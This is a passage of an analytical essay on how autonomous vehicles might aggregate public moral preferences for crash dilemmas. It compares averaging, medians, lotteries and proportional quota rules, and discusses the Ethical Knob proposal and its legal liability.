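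The minority has no such power. Its circle has a radius of only 0.3 and a centre 0.7 from the start, so the start lies outside it. Whatever the majority reports, the minority can turn the average by at most 25.4°, the angle whose sine is 0.3 ÷ 0.7. If the majority stays honest and the groups are 90° apart, the minority's best lie raises its share only from 26% to 28%.

As a result, the majority wins every contested case in any pure Nash equilibrium, where each group settles on a single report instead of picking one at random. If the average pointed in a different direction from the majority's true vector, the majority could gain by changing its report, so this would not be an equilibrium.

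In equilibrium, the minority reports a vector at a right angle to the majority's true one. If the minority's true vector is 90° from the majority's, its report is truthful and only the majority lies. A minority 60° away would exaggerate its disagreement, while one 150° away would understate it. The minority gains nothing from its choice of report, because the majority offsets it.

The poll would also become useless as a record of what people think. In our example, it would show that 70% of respondents mildly prefer to spare jaywalkers, although nobody has that preference.

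Sometimes no pure equilibrium exists. This happens when the angle between the groups is at least

180° − arcsin(α ÷ (1 − α))

For a minority of 30%, the threshold is about 154.6°. Beyond it, the groups are so nearly opposed that the minority cannot bring the average round to its own view. It can only push the average sideways, and pushing left is almost as good as pushing right. If it pushes left and the majority leans right to compensate, the minority then does better by pushing right as well, which moves the average about 51° away from the majority's true view. The majority responds by leaning left, and the cycle repeats.

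Groups of similar size are more prone to this. The threshold drops to about 125° for a minority of 45% and rises to about 174° for one of 10%. A government that polled people repeatedly and published the results could see the weights swing back and forth even though nobody had changed their mind.

### Whether the majority has to organise

So far, each group has acted as a single player. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that a group's members do not need to collude, as long as they know the direction of the average and the relative sizes of the groups. They reason that members of a group all want the same thing, so if uncoordinated answers led to a worse result for the group, at least one member would not be doing the best they could.

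That last step does not follow, because each member controls only one report, and a group can end up with a poor result that no member can improve alone.

The conclusion about the majority nevertheless holds if nobody coordinates. When the average lies between the two views, each member of the majority can move it slightly closer to their own view by exaggerating their report as much as possible, and each member of the minority can move it the other way. The majority has more people, so the average cannot stay there. It is stable only at the majority's true vector, where no member of the majority has any reason to change their report.

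Not everyone in the majority has to lie. If 30 of every 100 respondents care only about legal crossing, 30 members of the majority can cancel out that minority's influence by claiming to care only about sparing jaywalkers, while the other 40 answer truthfully.

The lack of an equilibrium, by contrast, does depend on collusion. The nearly opposed minority gained by switching all its reports from left to right at once. In a large poll, one person who switches alone only moves the average slightly the wrong way. Without an organiser, the cycle of strategic switching need not start, and the majority keeps winning.

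### Whether the assumptions hold

Assuming that each group is uniform can overstate the majority's influence. Suppose half of a 70% majority have vectors 60° to one side of the group's centre and the other half 60° to the other side. If they all answer honestly, their combined vector has length 0.35 instead of 0.7, so a united minority of 30% has almost as much influence. Feffer and colleagues say the problems they identify would persist if opinions within groups varied, but their proofs do not cover that case.

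The Moral Machine results do not show two opposing camps among demographic groups or clusters of countries. If the angles between groups' preferences are small, averaging truthful answers gives a nearly proportional result.

Individual differences may be larger. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, fitted a preference vector to each participant in four datasets. On kidney allocation and food donations, participants differed mainly in how strongly they held their preferences. On the Moral Machine's dilemmas, they differed in the direction of their preferences, so a vehicle that followed the average would face contested cases.

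The 26% also assumes that every kind of difference between outcomes is equally common, which is unlikely in real dilemmas. If most real crashes involved features that the minority cared about and the majority barely noticed, the minority would get its way far more than 26% of the time, and in the reverse case far less. The percentages in the table are therefore illustrations, not forecasts. The result about lying doesn't depend on how common each kind of difference is, because a vehicle that uses the majority's true vector agrees with the majority in every dilemma.

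To choose the right lie, the majority needs to know roughly how large the minority is and what it will report. Published percentages may not reveal this. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that populations with different group sizes can produce identical results when a pollster publishes only the percentage of people who prefer each option in every pair. But if a pollster publishes the averaged weights and then repeats the survey, respondents can see which weights are higher than they want and adjust their answers.

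The weakest assumption is that ordinary respondents would bother to lie. In a poll of 1.3 million people split 70/30 between two vectors 90° apart, a member of the majority who switches from the truth to the most effective lie changes the vehicle's decision in about one dilemma in five million. Dilemmas of this kind are already rare, so the person gains practically nothing. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats people who give feedback as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but few people who answer an online poll about crashes will have looked up that rule.

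Many respondents may not have fixed preferences to misreport. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often make up an answer on the spot without holding a real opinion. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. For 18.6% of prompts in two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Crash dilemmas may produce steadier answers, though the kidney experiments in the previous section suggest that controversial dilemmas do not.

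An organised campaign is a more serious threat than individual liars, especially in a small poll. In the food donation project, a handful of participants acting together could have noticeably shifted the weights. A few members of an expert panel on vehicle ethics could shift its results in the same way.

Noothigattu and colleagues' system would be easier to manipulate than the model because it does not fix the length of a preference vector and gives rigid voters more influence. A campaign could therefore coach its supporters to decide every dilemma by a single feature. A 30% minority would outweigh the majority if its vectors were more than 2.3 times as long. If vector length had no limit, each group could always cancel the other's report, so no pair of reports would be stable.

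Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single dishonest participant can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad. Their proof concerns a method that, like averaging, aims for the highest average of everyone's learned scores. In their example, the dishonest participant disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates the importance of a feature that nobody cares about. They do not show how often this would happen in practice, but scaling every vector to the same length before averaging would be an easy precaution for a moral poll.

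### Medians and case-by-case votes

Replacing the mean with a median is an obvious remedy for exaggeration. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight separately. Ana, Ben and Carla all give each elderly person a weight of 1, and they give each child weights of 1, 1 and 4 respectively. Both medians are 1, so the vehicle saves the three elderly pedestrians instead of the two children. Carla could raise her weight for children to 400 without changing the result.

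In the two-group model, taking the median of each weight is stable and gives nobody a reason to lie. But more than half of the respondents report the majority's vector, so the median of every weight is the majority's. The minority therefore loses every contested case even when everyone is honest, whereas honest averaging would have given it some influence. The median prevents manipulation here by giving the majority the result it could have obtained by lying under averaging.

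Another version, the geometric median, is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the reported vectors. In this model, it also equals the majority's vector. Feffer and colleagues cite a proof that it is not strategy-proof in general, meaning that an individual can sometimes gain by lying. According to the work they cite, no individual can gain by lying under the coordinate-wise median, but a group acting together still can.

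Even that protection weakens when software has to learn the weights from a limited number of answers. Kleine Buening's group designed a cautious version for this situation that calculates a range of plausible weight vectors for each person, takes coordinate-wise medians across those ranges, and picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable result. They prove that a person's gain from lying stays below a limit that grows with the square root of d ÷ n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of answers per person, so halving the limit takes four times as many answers.

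This would offer little protection in the Moral Machine, where the typical visitor gave fewer answers than there are features. The proof also assumes that the system can raise or lower each feature independently. The features Noothigattu's group used do not allow this, because the total number of people at risk is always the sum of the character counts.

Strategy-proofness can also lower average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without additional assumptions about the problem, no strategy-proof method with k participants can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest achievable average satisfaction. This is again a worst-case result. Their median method avoids the limit by making such assumptions and allowing small gains from lying.

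Instead of combining weights, the software could let people's models vote on each dilemma. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is strategy-proof if preferences are weighted sums and an extra vote for an outcome never makes the vehicle less likely to choose it. Each model votes for one side, so exaggerating a weight achieves nothing, and voting against one's own preference can only help the other side. They assume that the software already knows each person's reported vector exactly, so they don't address how to learn it from a few answers.

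Case-by-case voting therefore removes the incentive to lie that averaging creates, but it does not settle how much the minority should get. If the majority decides each case, the minority in the two-group model again gets nothing, even in the cases it cares about far more than the majority does.

Kim and colleagues want each group's favourite option to have a chance of winning that reflects the group's size, and they want to limit how far a group can raise that chance by lying. They show that standard RLHF fails on both counts. With two options and an almost even split, it always picks the slightly larger group's favourite, and a tiny shift in opinion reverses the outcome. Feffer and colleagues point to a simpler rule, random dictatorship, which picks one respondent at random and follows that person's choice. This gives the minority exactly its proportional share in expectation, but they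 add that economists have called the rule unattractive because it leaves too much to chance.

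## Proportional response: lotteries and quotas

A fleet of AVs could give each view its proportional share of contested cases in three ways.

- With a lottery in each case, the vehicle draws one respondent at random when a contested case arises and does what that person would prefer.
- With a fixed draw, the manufacturer draws one respondent for each vehicle before delivery, and the vehicle follows that person's preferences for as long as it is on the road.
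- With a quota, the fleet keeps a record of past contested cases, and each new decision keeps the totals in line with the shares in the poll.

### Drawing a ballot from a hat

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes the simplest such lottery, random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random from all those cast and chooses the option ranked first on it. A vehicle would draw a stored preference vector instead of a ballot and use it to score the available manoeuvres.

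The rule is strategy-proof because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and the drawn ballot alone decides the case. A respondent who lies can only replace their favourite outcome with one they like less. Exaggerating does not help either, because larger weights do not raise a person's chance of selection. The rule is also proportional in expectation, since every ballot is equally likely to be drawn.

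Gibbard proves that few other rules are strategy-proof. He considers every procedure in which voters rank the options and the rankings determine each option's chance of winning. Any such procedure that is strategy-proof is equivalent to a lottery over simpler ones, each of which either gives a single voter all the influence or can only produce one of two fixed options. If there are at least three options and the procedure must never choose one that everybody ranks below some other option, the only strategy-proof procedures are lotteries over dictators.

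In a dilemma with two outcomes, an ordinary majority vote is also strategy-proof, so the reason to prefer a lottery in that case is proportionality. If the vehicle can brake, swerve left or swerve right, voting rules such as the Borda count are no longer strategy-proof, but random dictatorship still is. Gibbard saw his theorem as bad news because he considered all such mixtures "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions".

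One defect of random dictatorship is that it ignores compromises. Suppose that half of respondents give braking a score of 10, swerving left 9 and swerving right 0, while the other half give swerving right 10, swerving left 9 and braking 0. The lottery picks braking or swerving right, so each group can expect an average score of 5. Swerving left would give everyone 9, but it never wins because nobody ranks it first. Zeckhauser (1973), in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, similarly concluded that the structure of voting schemes that elicit honest preferences leads to inefficient outcomes.

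According to Gibbard, Zeckhauser also described a variant that gives each voter several ballots, more for their first choice than for their second. With two ballots for the first choice and one for the second, each manoeuvre in this example wins a third of the time, and the expected score rises to 6.3. But a vehicle using this variant would sometimes swerve left even if everyone preferred braking. Random dictatorship is therefore better suited to forced choices between two outcomes than to everyday decisions such as lane position, where a compromise usually exists.

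Respondents who are indifferent between some outcomes cause another problem. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no version of random dictatorship that allows for indifference is both efficient and strategy-proof. With only two outcomes, the vehicle could avoid this problem by drawing again whenever it picked an indifferent respondent.

People who want equal treatment are not indifferent, though, and drawing again whenever the lottery picks one of them would ignore their view. Most respondents in Bigman and Gray's corrected experiment chose equal treatment over saving children. If a vehicle drew from all the respondents and tossed a coin whenever it picked someone who wanted equal treatment, the children would survive about 69% of the time. If it drew again instead, they would survive more than 99% of the time. The lottery's neutrality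 therefore depends on the questionnaire and on how the programmer interprets "equally".

### What 1,000 cases would look like

In the original 70/30 example, the lottery would produce about 700 A outcomes, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from 700) of √(1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 14.5. The total would fall between 672 and 728 roughly 95% of the time. A quota gives exactly 700.

Lotteries and quotas differ more when cases are rare. If only three contested cases arise, the lottery has a 34% chance of choosing A every time, so the minority's preference may not be followed for years.

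A fixed draw produces the same spread as the lottery if no vehicle meets more than one contested case. If 100 vehicles met ten cases each, the standard deviation would rise to about 46, because each draw would decide ten cases. A manufacturer that made a single draw for its whole fleet would produce 1,000 A outcomes or none, so the fixed draw is proportional in practice only if there are many separate draws.

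All three designs satisfy fewer people on average than majority rule. Under majority rule, a randomly chosen respondent has a 70% chance of seeing their own view followed. Under proportional response, the chance is 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The minority's satisfaction rises from 0% to 30% and the majority's falls from 100% to 70%, and the average falls because the majority is larger.

Proportional response can also cause more deaths than majority rule. Suppose that A kills one person and B kills five. Majority rule leads to one death per case and proportional response to an average of 2.2 (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5), or 1,200 additional deaths over 1,000 cases. If the majority preferred the deadlier outcome, proportional response would save lives instead, but polls suggest that most people want to save the larger group. When both outcomes kill the same number of people, as in a choice between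 one child and one elderly person, proportional response causes no extra deaths.

### Keeping a running account

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, by Chandak, Goel and Peters, adapts three voting rules to a series of decisions. Only Sequential Phragmén works when cases must be decided as they arise and their total number is unknown. It is based on a method that Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894 for elections to the Swedish parliament.

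Each decision creates a load of 1, which the rule divides among the people who support the chosen outcome. The rule calculates the load each outcome would leave its supporters with and picks the outcome with the lowest load. People who have often had their way carry a heavier load, so they have less influence on the next decision.

The table applies this to ten respondents, seven of whom always prefer A and three of whom always prefer B.

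| Case | Load on each A supporter if A wins | Load on each B supporter if B wins | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.33 | A |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.33 | A |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.33 | B |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.67 | A |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | A |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.67 | B |
| 7 | 0.71 | 1.00 | A |
| 8 | 0.86 | 1.00 | A |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |

Whichever outcome loses the tie in case 9 wins case 10. All ten respondents then have a load of 1 and the pattern starts again, so 1,000 cases produce exactly 700 A outcomes and 300 B outcomes.

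Chandak and colleagues prove a more general guarantee for groups that agree only some of the time. If 30% of voters agree with one another in 500 of 1,000 cases, at least 150 of the 1,000 decisions will have the support of at least one member of that group. That member can differ from one decision to the next, so in theory each person could be satisfied much less often. This does not matter with two blocs that always disagree, because a decision that satisfies one member of a bloc satisfies all of them. Each bloc then has at least its proportional share of the decisions, rounded down, after every case.

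The second rule, the Method of Equal Shares, gives each voter an equal budget and charges each decision to its supporters. It picks the outcome that costs each supporter least and sets the price so that the budgets last for the whole series. It protects individual members of a group better if the group agrees in every case, but the number of cases must be known in advance. In the 70/30 example, A always costs less per supporter, so A wins the first 700 cases and B wins the last 300. If the price were set for 1,000 cases but the fleet met only 600, the minority would win none of them.

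The third rule, Proportional Approval Voting, offers the strongest guarantees but must be applied to all the cases together. The first decision that satisfies a voter adds 1 point to the total, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The rule chooses the series of decisions with the highest total.

Nobody can list future crashes in this way, but a regulator could list types of dilemma. If there were 20 types and two blocs disagreed about all of them, the rule would let a 30% minority decide six. People could read the resulting fixed rule book in advance, but it would divide actual crashes proportionally only if all the types were equally common.

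None of the three rules is strategy-proof, and Chandak and colleagues cite proofs that no proportional rule in their setting can be. Sequential Phragmén, for instance, can reward people for pretending to prefer the losing option. Suppose all ten respondents prefer A in the first case and split seven to three in every later case. If everyone is honest, the minority wins the third contested case. If the minority pretends to prefer B in the first case, A still wins, but only the other seven carry the load for it, so the minority wins the second contested case instead. This can backfire if the minority's load is already low enough, because the vehicle will then act on the false preference and choose an outcome that everybody dislikes.

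A quota also requires vehicles to share an up-to-date record of previous cases. Two crashes in the same minute could both rely on the old totals, though a later decision could correct the balance. The moral problem is harder to fix. In case 3, the vehicle chooses B only because two earlier vehicles chose A. The people who die have no connection with those crashes, and their families might find this explanation no better than a coin toss.

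### A test with Moral Machine data

Chandak and colleagues also tested their rules on Moral Machine answers. Because individual visitors had answered so few questions, they trained one preference model for each of 197 countries and used the models' predictions as votes. Each of 100 rounds had 100 options, and each country approved only its favourite. The researchers selected options on which the models disagreed strongly, because the countries mostly agreed on randomly chosen ones.

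The test compared five proportional rules, including the three above, with a single model trained on answers from all the countries, which chose the most popular option in 84% of rounds. The proportional rules distributed satisfaction more evenly and did more for the least satisfied countries. This suggests that a quota can help when disagreement is real. However, the test provides little evidence about emergencies with two or three manoeuvres, and it gave each country the same weight regardless of population. The researchers warn that the results do not show that such models are ready to use.

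They also applied the rules to ballots from local districts in California and Colorado, where Proportional Approval Voting made voters' satisfaction more equal while barely lowering the average. In the 70/30 example, the average fell from 70% to 58%. The drop was probably smaller in the districts because voters did not form two blocs that disagreed about everything, so the rule could give minorities some wins where the majority was narrow. For AVs, the drop in average satisfaction under a proportional rule would likewise depend on whether the same people kept losing.

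### Proportionality with one fixed vector

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, show that a vehicle can also achieve proportional results over time without a lottery or a record of past cases. They replace the ordinary average of preference vectors with the angular mean, the vector with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's vectors.

With two groups and a 30% minority, the angular mean lies 30% of the way from the majority's vector to the minority's. If the groups are 90° apart, the angular mean is 27° from the majority's vector, while the ordinary average is 23.2° from it. If they are 170° apart, the figures are 51° and 7.3°. The minority therefore wins 30% of contested cases, however far apart the groups are, when differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction.

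As with ordinary averaging, this works only if the cases vary. If 1,000 cases were identical, one side would win them all. The angular mean isn't strategy-proof either. If the groups are 90° apart, the majority can cancel the minority's influence by reporting a vector about 39° away from its true one, on the side opposite the minority. But publishing the vector makes a vehicle's decisions predictable, unlike those made by lottery.

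With more than two groups, each group is guaranteed to agree with at least a proportional share of all decisions, contested or not. Baharav and colleagues tested this on preference vectors learned from 137 voters' Moral Machine data. The average angle between two voters' vectors was only 21°, and under all five rules tested, including ordinary averaging, even the least satisfied voter agreed with the outcome of about 81% of comparisons.

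The researchers then kept only the two features that produced the greatest disagreement. Ordinary averaging now matched the least satisfied voter's choice in 0.3% of comparisons, and the angular mean in 1.4%. The angular mean meets the guarantee, because one voter in 137 is entitled to only 0.7%, but that voter would hardly notice the improvement. A rule that reduces voters' influence after they get their way reached 22%. The angular mean is therefore more useful to a sizeable minority than to someone with unusual views.

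### Lotteries between lives

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagines a person with enough of a drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives all six an equal chance of survival. Each patient would lose only their own life, and nobody experiences five deaths, so he denies that five deaths are worse than one simply because there are more of them.

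John Broome's *Fairness* (1990) argues that when people have claims to a good, meaning that someone owes it to them, fairness requires satisfying those claims in proportion to their strength. When several people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, a lottery gives each at least a chance. Unlike Taurek, Broome accepts that the benefit of saving more people can outweigh fairness.

Later philosophers have defended weighted lotteries, which give larger groups a better chance without ignoring smaller ones. Jens Timmermann's *The Individualist Lottery* (2004) proposes drawing one person at random from everyone in danger. The rescuer saves that person and anyone else who can be saved in the same way, so a group of five has a five-in-six chance against one person. Ben Saunders also defended weighted lotteries in 2009. Their appeal is that each additional person improves a group's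 chance of being saved, whereas a coin toss gives five people the same chance as one.

Timmermann's method resembles random dictatorship, but it draws from the people in danger rather than from the respondents. The table compares four rules in a hypothetical case where either one person or five must die and 70% of respondents want to save the five.

| Rule | Chance that the five survive | Expected deaths |
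|---|---|---|
| Always save the larger group | 100% | 1.00 |
| Lottery weighted by the number of people in danger | 83% | 1.67 |
| Lottery weighted by votes | 70% | 2.20 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 3.00 |

Weights based on votes can also reflect prejudices that weights based on the number of people at risk exclude. Moral Machine visitors spared people of higher social status in about 68% of the relevant choices. If a lottery copied those choices, a wealthy pedestrian would have about twice a poor pedestrian's chance of survival. Broome's argument could support this only if status gave someone a stronger claim to life, and Taurek's principle would give both pedestrians the same chance.

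The philosophical case for lotteries between lives only partly supports proportional response. Taurek, Broome and Timmermann are concerned with fairness to the people in danger, but a vote-weighted lottery is mainly fair to the respondents, most of whom will never be involved in the crash. The quota is even further from the philosophers' idea, because once the account determines the next outcome, one side has no chance.

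### Chance, reasons and responsibility

Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, describes an AV that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman. Choosing by age seems to violate the code of ethics of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which rejects age discrimination. Lin considers choosing at random instead, but finds this troubling because there may be reasons to prefer one person over the other. He also points out that programmers, unlike startled drivers, have time to think and so bear more responsibility.

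A defender of vote-weighted lotteries can reply that the weights come from people's reasons, and that chance only decides which reasons apply when people disagree. This fairly answers the complaint that nobody has deliberated, but it brings back the problem of age discrimination. If 70% of respondents would save the girl, the older woman has a lower chance of being saved because of her age. An even coin toss avoids that discrimination but ignores the respondents' views.

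A stronger objection applies when the groups differ in size. Suppose six people know that one of them will be alone in a crash and the other five will be together, and that each is equally likely to be the one alone. A vehicle that always saves the five gives each person an 83% chance of survival. A lottery that saves the five 70% of the time and the one 30% of the time reduces this to 63%, so all six would have reason to reject it beforehand. Someone who usually travels alone has less reason to accept this argument, but the lottery still saves fewer people on average.

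Another worry is that random dictatorship lets one person settle a grave matter. Feffer and colleagues note that Zeckhauser doubted whether this was appropriate for "momentous social decisions". They also cite an argument that people may trust their colleagues' judgement more than that of a random member of the public.

With two outcomes, the first worry is partly about presentation. Drawing a random respondent from a population split 70/30 gives the same odds as using a random number weighted 70/30, and no identifiable person has to make the decision. The second worry is more serious, because the lottery gives weight to careless and extreme answers that majority rule would outvote. Moral Machine visitors chose to save pets over humans about 21% of the time, so a lottery based on their choices would kill people to save animals in about one in five such cases. Proportional response therefore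 needs limits on which views are included in the draw.

### Predicting and auditing a random vehicle

Under a 70/30 lottery, even the best guess about what the AV will do in the next case will be wrong 30% of the time, which makes it harder for other vehicles to coordinate with it.

However, predictability also has a drawback. Lin gives the example of an AV that must hit one of two motorcyclists. If it always hits the rider wearing a helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive, motorcyclists have a reason not to wear one. An even lottery removes this incentive, and a 70/30 lottery weakens it.

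The lack of an audit trail is easier to fix. Software usually generates random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. A manufacturer could give the regulator a sealed copy of each vehicle's seed before delivery. During an incident, the vehicle would record its position in the sequence, the weights it used and what its sensors detected. Investigators could then repeat the calculation to check that nobody had changed the result or skipped an unwelcome number.

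The vehicle would also have to make only one draw per incident. Motion planners update their plans several times a second, so a new draw at each update could make the vehicle switch manoeuvres partway through.

A logged seed lets people check a decision afterwards, but it must stay secret beforehand, so it does not help them predict the decision. It also gives a bereaved family no reason why the draw went against their relative. A fixed draw is easier to predict, because a public register could list the preferences that each vehicle follows. But if buyers used the register to reject vehicles with preferences they disliked, or to swap them after delivery, the fixed draw would gradually turn into user choice.

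## The Ethical Knob: letting the passenger choose

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes letting passengers choose their vehicle's ethics. The AV would have a control that sets how much the passenger's life counts relative to other people's. The manufacturer would only have to make sure that the vehicle acts on the setting.

A law that made every AV impartial might discourage people from using them, while manufacturers who fixed the settings themselves would tend to favour the passengers who buy or rent their cars. *The Ethical Knob* explores user choice as a way to avoid both problems. *Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles* also proposes the knob, but makes the firmer claim that only the passenger should decide.

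### Three modes and three crashes

The basic knob has three positions. In altruistic mode, the AV always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In impartial mode, it counts every life equally and minimises deaths. In egoistic mode, it always protects its passengers, however many others die. Contissa and colleagues apply these modes to three crash scenarios from Bonnefon and colleagues.

| The AV must kill | Altruistic | Impartial | Egoistic |
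|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians or one passer-by | Passer-by dies | Passer-by dies | Passer-by dies |
| One pedestrian or its passenger | Passenger dies | Tie | Pedestrian dies |
| Several pedestrians or its passenger | Passenger dies | Passenger dies | Pedestrians die |

The tie in the second scenario needs a further rule, which could favour the passenger, favour the pedestrian or pick one at random.

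In the first scenario, the passenger is not in danger, so the AV minimises deaths regardless of the setting. In the earlier choice between three elderly pedestrians and two children, it would likewise save the three, whatever its passenger or 30% of the public thought about age. The knob therefore covers only some of the questions in moral polls, but these include one on which people are closely divided. Moral Machine visitors spared pedestrians over passengers only about 55% of the time.

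Buyers could make a similar choice by picking a car with a fixed setting, but a knob lets them change it later. Contissa and colleagues give the example of someone who turns the knob when a child is on board. They also suggest that egoistic mode could protect the passenger's family as well as the passenger.

### The continuous version

Three positions are enough if the AV knows who will die. In a real emergency it would have only probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns continuously. Its position, x, is the weight of the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight of a third party's. The AV multiplies each weight by the probability of death:

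expected harm of swerving = x × probability that the passenger dies

expected harm of going straight = (1 − x) × probability that the third party dies

It then chooses the manoeuvre with the lower result.

At x = 0.6, the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much as the third party's. Suppose that swerving would kill the passenger with probability 0.5, and going straight would kill the third party with probability 0.9. The weighted expected harms are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight, so the AV swerves. If the third party's risk is 0.7 instead, the harm of going straight falls to 0.28 and the AV goes straight. An impartial AV would still swerve, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 is less than 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. In this case the passenger's setting raises the expected number of deaths from 0.5 to 0.7.

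For groups, the AV also multiplies each score by the number of people at risk. With four passengers, two third parties and the original probabilities, swerving scores 4 × 0.30 = 1.20 and going straight scores 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, so the AV goes straight.

When one life is at stake on each side, the AV swerves only if the passenger's risk is less than (1 − x) ÷ x times the third party's. The table applies this rule to cases where going straight would certainly kill a pedestrian.

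| Knob position (x) | Third-party lives that equal one passenger's | Highest risk the AV accepts for its passenger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1% |

Contissa and colleagues find the upper end of this scale hard to accept. At 0.95, an AV would kill the pedestrian rather than swerve and take a 10% risk of killing its passenger. At 0.99, it would do so to avoid a 2% risk. At 1, the egoistic mode, the slightest risk to the passenger would outweigh any number of other lives. Passengers who ask a car to protect them first may not intend these trade-offs.

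The knob also leaves some ethical choices to the programmer. Suppose going straight gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60% chance. Minimising expected deaths means going straight, which leads to 0.9 expected deaths instead of 1.8. An algorithm inspired by John Rawls, the philosopher who wanted institutions to favour the worst-off, would swerve, because the person in most danger then faces a 60% risk instead of 90%. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive, because people who did not know which of the four they would be would have a 22.5% chance of dying if the AV went straight and a 45% chance if it swerved. Their argument is persuasive, but the knob does not let the passenger choose between the two rules.

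A more ambitious control could let passengers choose between ethical theories. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a component that learns from human feedback to make an AV's crash decisions under either utilitarianism or Kantianism. Kantianism forbids using people merely as instruments, whatever the outcome. Such a control would cover more dilemmas than the knob, but passengers would find it harder to predict how their choice would affect a particular crash.

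### Who would be liable

The main legal advantage of the knob comes from the defence of necessity, which can excuse people who harm someone else to escape a grave danger. Countries define the defence differently, but Contissa and colleagues identify two common requirements. The person must face a present danger of serious bodily harm that they did not voluntarily cause and cannot otherwise avoid, and their action must be proportionate to that danger. In lecture slides on the knob, Contissa and colleagues illustrate the defence with two climbers hanging over a precipice from a fraying rope that cannot hold them both. The upper climber cuts the lower one loose and survives.

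The next table summarises their view of whether the law could accept a decision to stay on course in the three scenarios.

| Who decides | Several pedestrians die, not one passer-by | One pedestrian dies, not the passenger or driver | Several pedestrians die, not the passenger or driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | Yes | Yes, by necessity | Yes, by necessity |
| Programmer | Doubtful | Depends on the country | No |
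| Passenger with a knob | No | Possibly, by necessity | Possibly, by necessity |

In the first scenario, a human driver can appeal to the difference between killing someone and letting people die. A programmer or passenger who decides in advance has deliberately chosen what the vehicle will do either way, so the distinction no longer helps them.

In the other two scenarios, the driver acts to save their own life. The programmer is in no danger, and legal systems disagree about whether necessity covers someone who kills one stranger to save another. Even where it does, Contissa and colleagues think no jurisdiction would accept a program that kills several people to save one. But the passenger's own life is at stake, so they argue the necessity defence may apply, even though the passenger chose the setting before the crash.

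Contissa and colleagues treat the timing of the choice inconsistently. They deny the passenger the distinction between killing and letting die because the passenger chose in advance, yet they allow a defence that requires a present danger. Someone who turns a dial at home is not in danger. A court might accept that the danger only has to be present when the AV carries out the passenger's instruction, but it might also say that someone with time to think should have chosen differently. Proportionality also limits the defence, since avoiding a 2% risk hardly justifies causing a certain death. Contissa and colleagues leave it to regulators or courts to decide how much selfishness the law should tolerate.

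Even if necessity rules out criminal punishment, the passenger may still have to compensate the victim or the victim's family. Insurance would normally cover this. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more, or offer less cover, to people who choose egoistic settings, because those settings increase the risk to others.

Manufacturers would have roughly the same liability as for ordinary cars, which could make it easier to bring AVs to market. But if the knob allows an illegal setting, Contissa and colleagues would hold both the passenger and the manufacturer liable.

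### Autonomy and its limits

The philosopher Jason Millar makes a moral case for user choice in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). He imagines an AV approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road when a child falls in front of the entrance. The AV can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its occupant. Millar thinks this dilemma has no correct answer and is an end-of-life decision for the person in the car. Doctors let patients decide whether to have chemotherapy or to be resuscitated, because imposing an answer would be paternalistic. In his view, designers who decide what happens at the tunnel are paternalistic in the same way.

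Millar expects people's choices to reflect their moral commitments. A very old person might always want to save the child, and a devoted animal lover might choose to hit the wall even to avoid a deer. He does not want designers to ask about everything, since that would delay a technology that could prevent many crashes. Designers would ask only when the moral stakes were high enough, as in medicine.

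The medical comparison supports only the half of the knob's range that favours other people. A patient who refuses resuscitation gives up their own life, and so does someone who travels alone and sets the knob below 0.5. Overruling that person for their own good would be paternalistic. But a passenger who sets it to 0.95 is mainly deciding what happens to other people, and preventing this protects the child at the tunnel, who has no say in the setting. Autonomy is therefore a good argument for allowing self-sacrifice and a much weaker one for allowing people to put themselves first. The necessity defence matters mainly for passengers who put themselves first.

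Santoni de Sio and Fossa distinguish three kinds of autonomy: making one's own driving decisions, being free to pursue a good life through mobility, and having the opportunity to influence public decisions about transport. A knob serves the first kind, while a well-run poll could serve the third, including for pedestrians who never ride in an AV.

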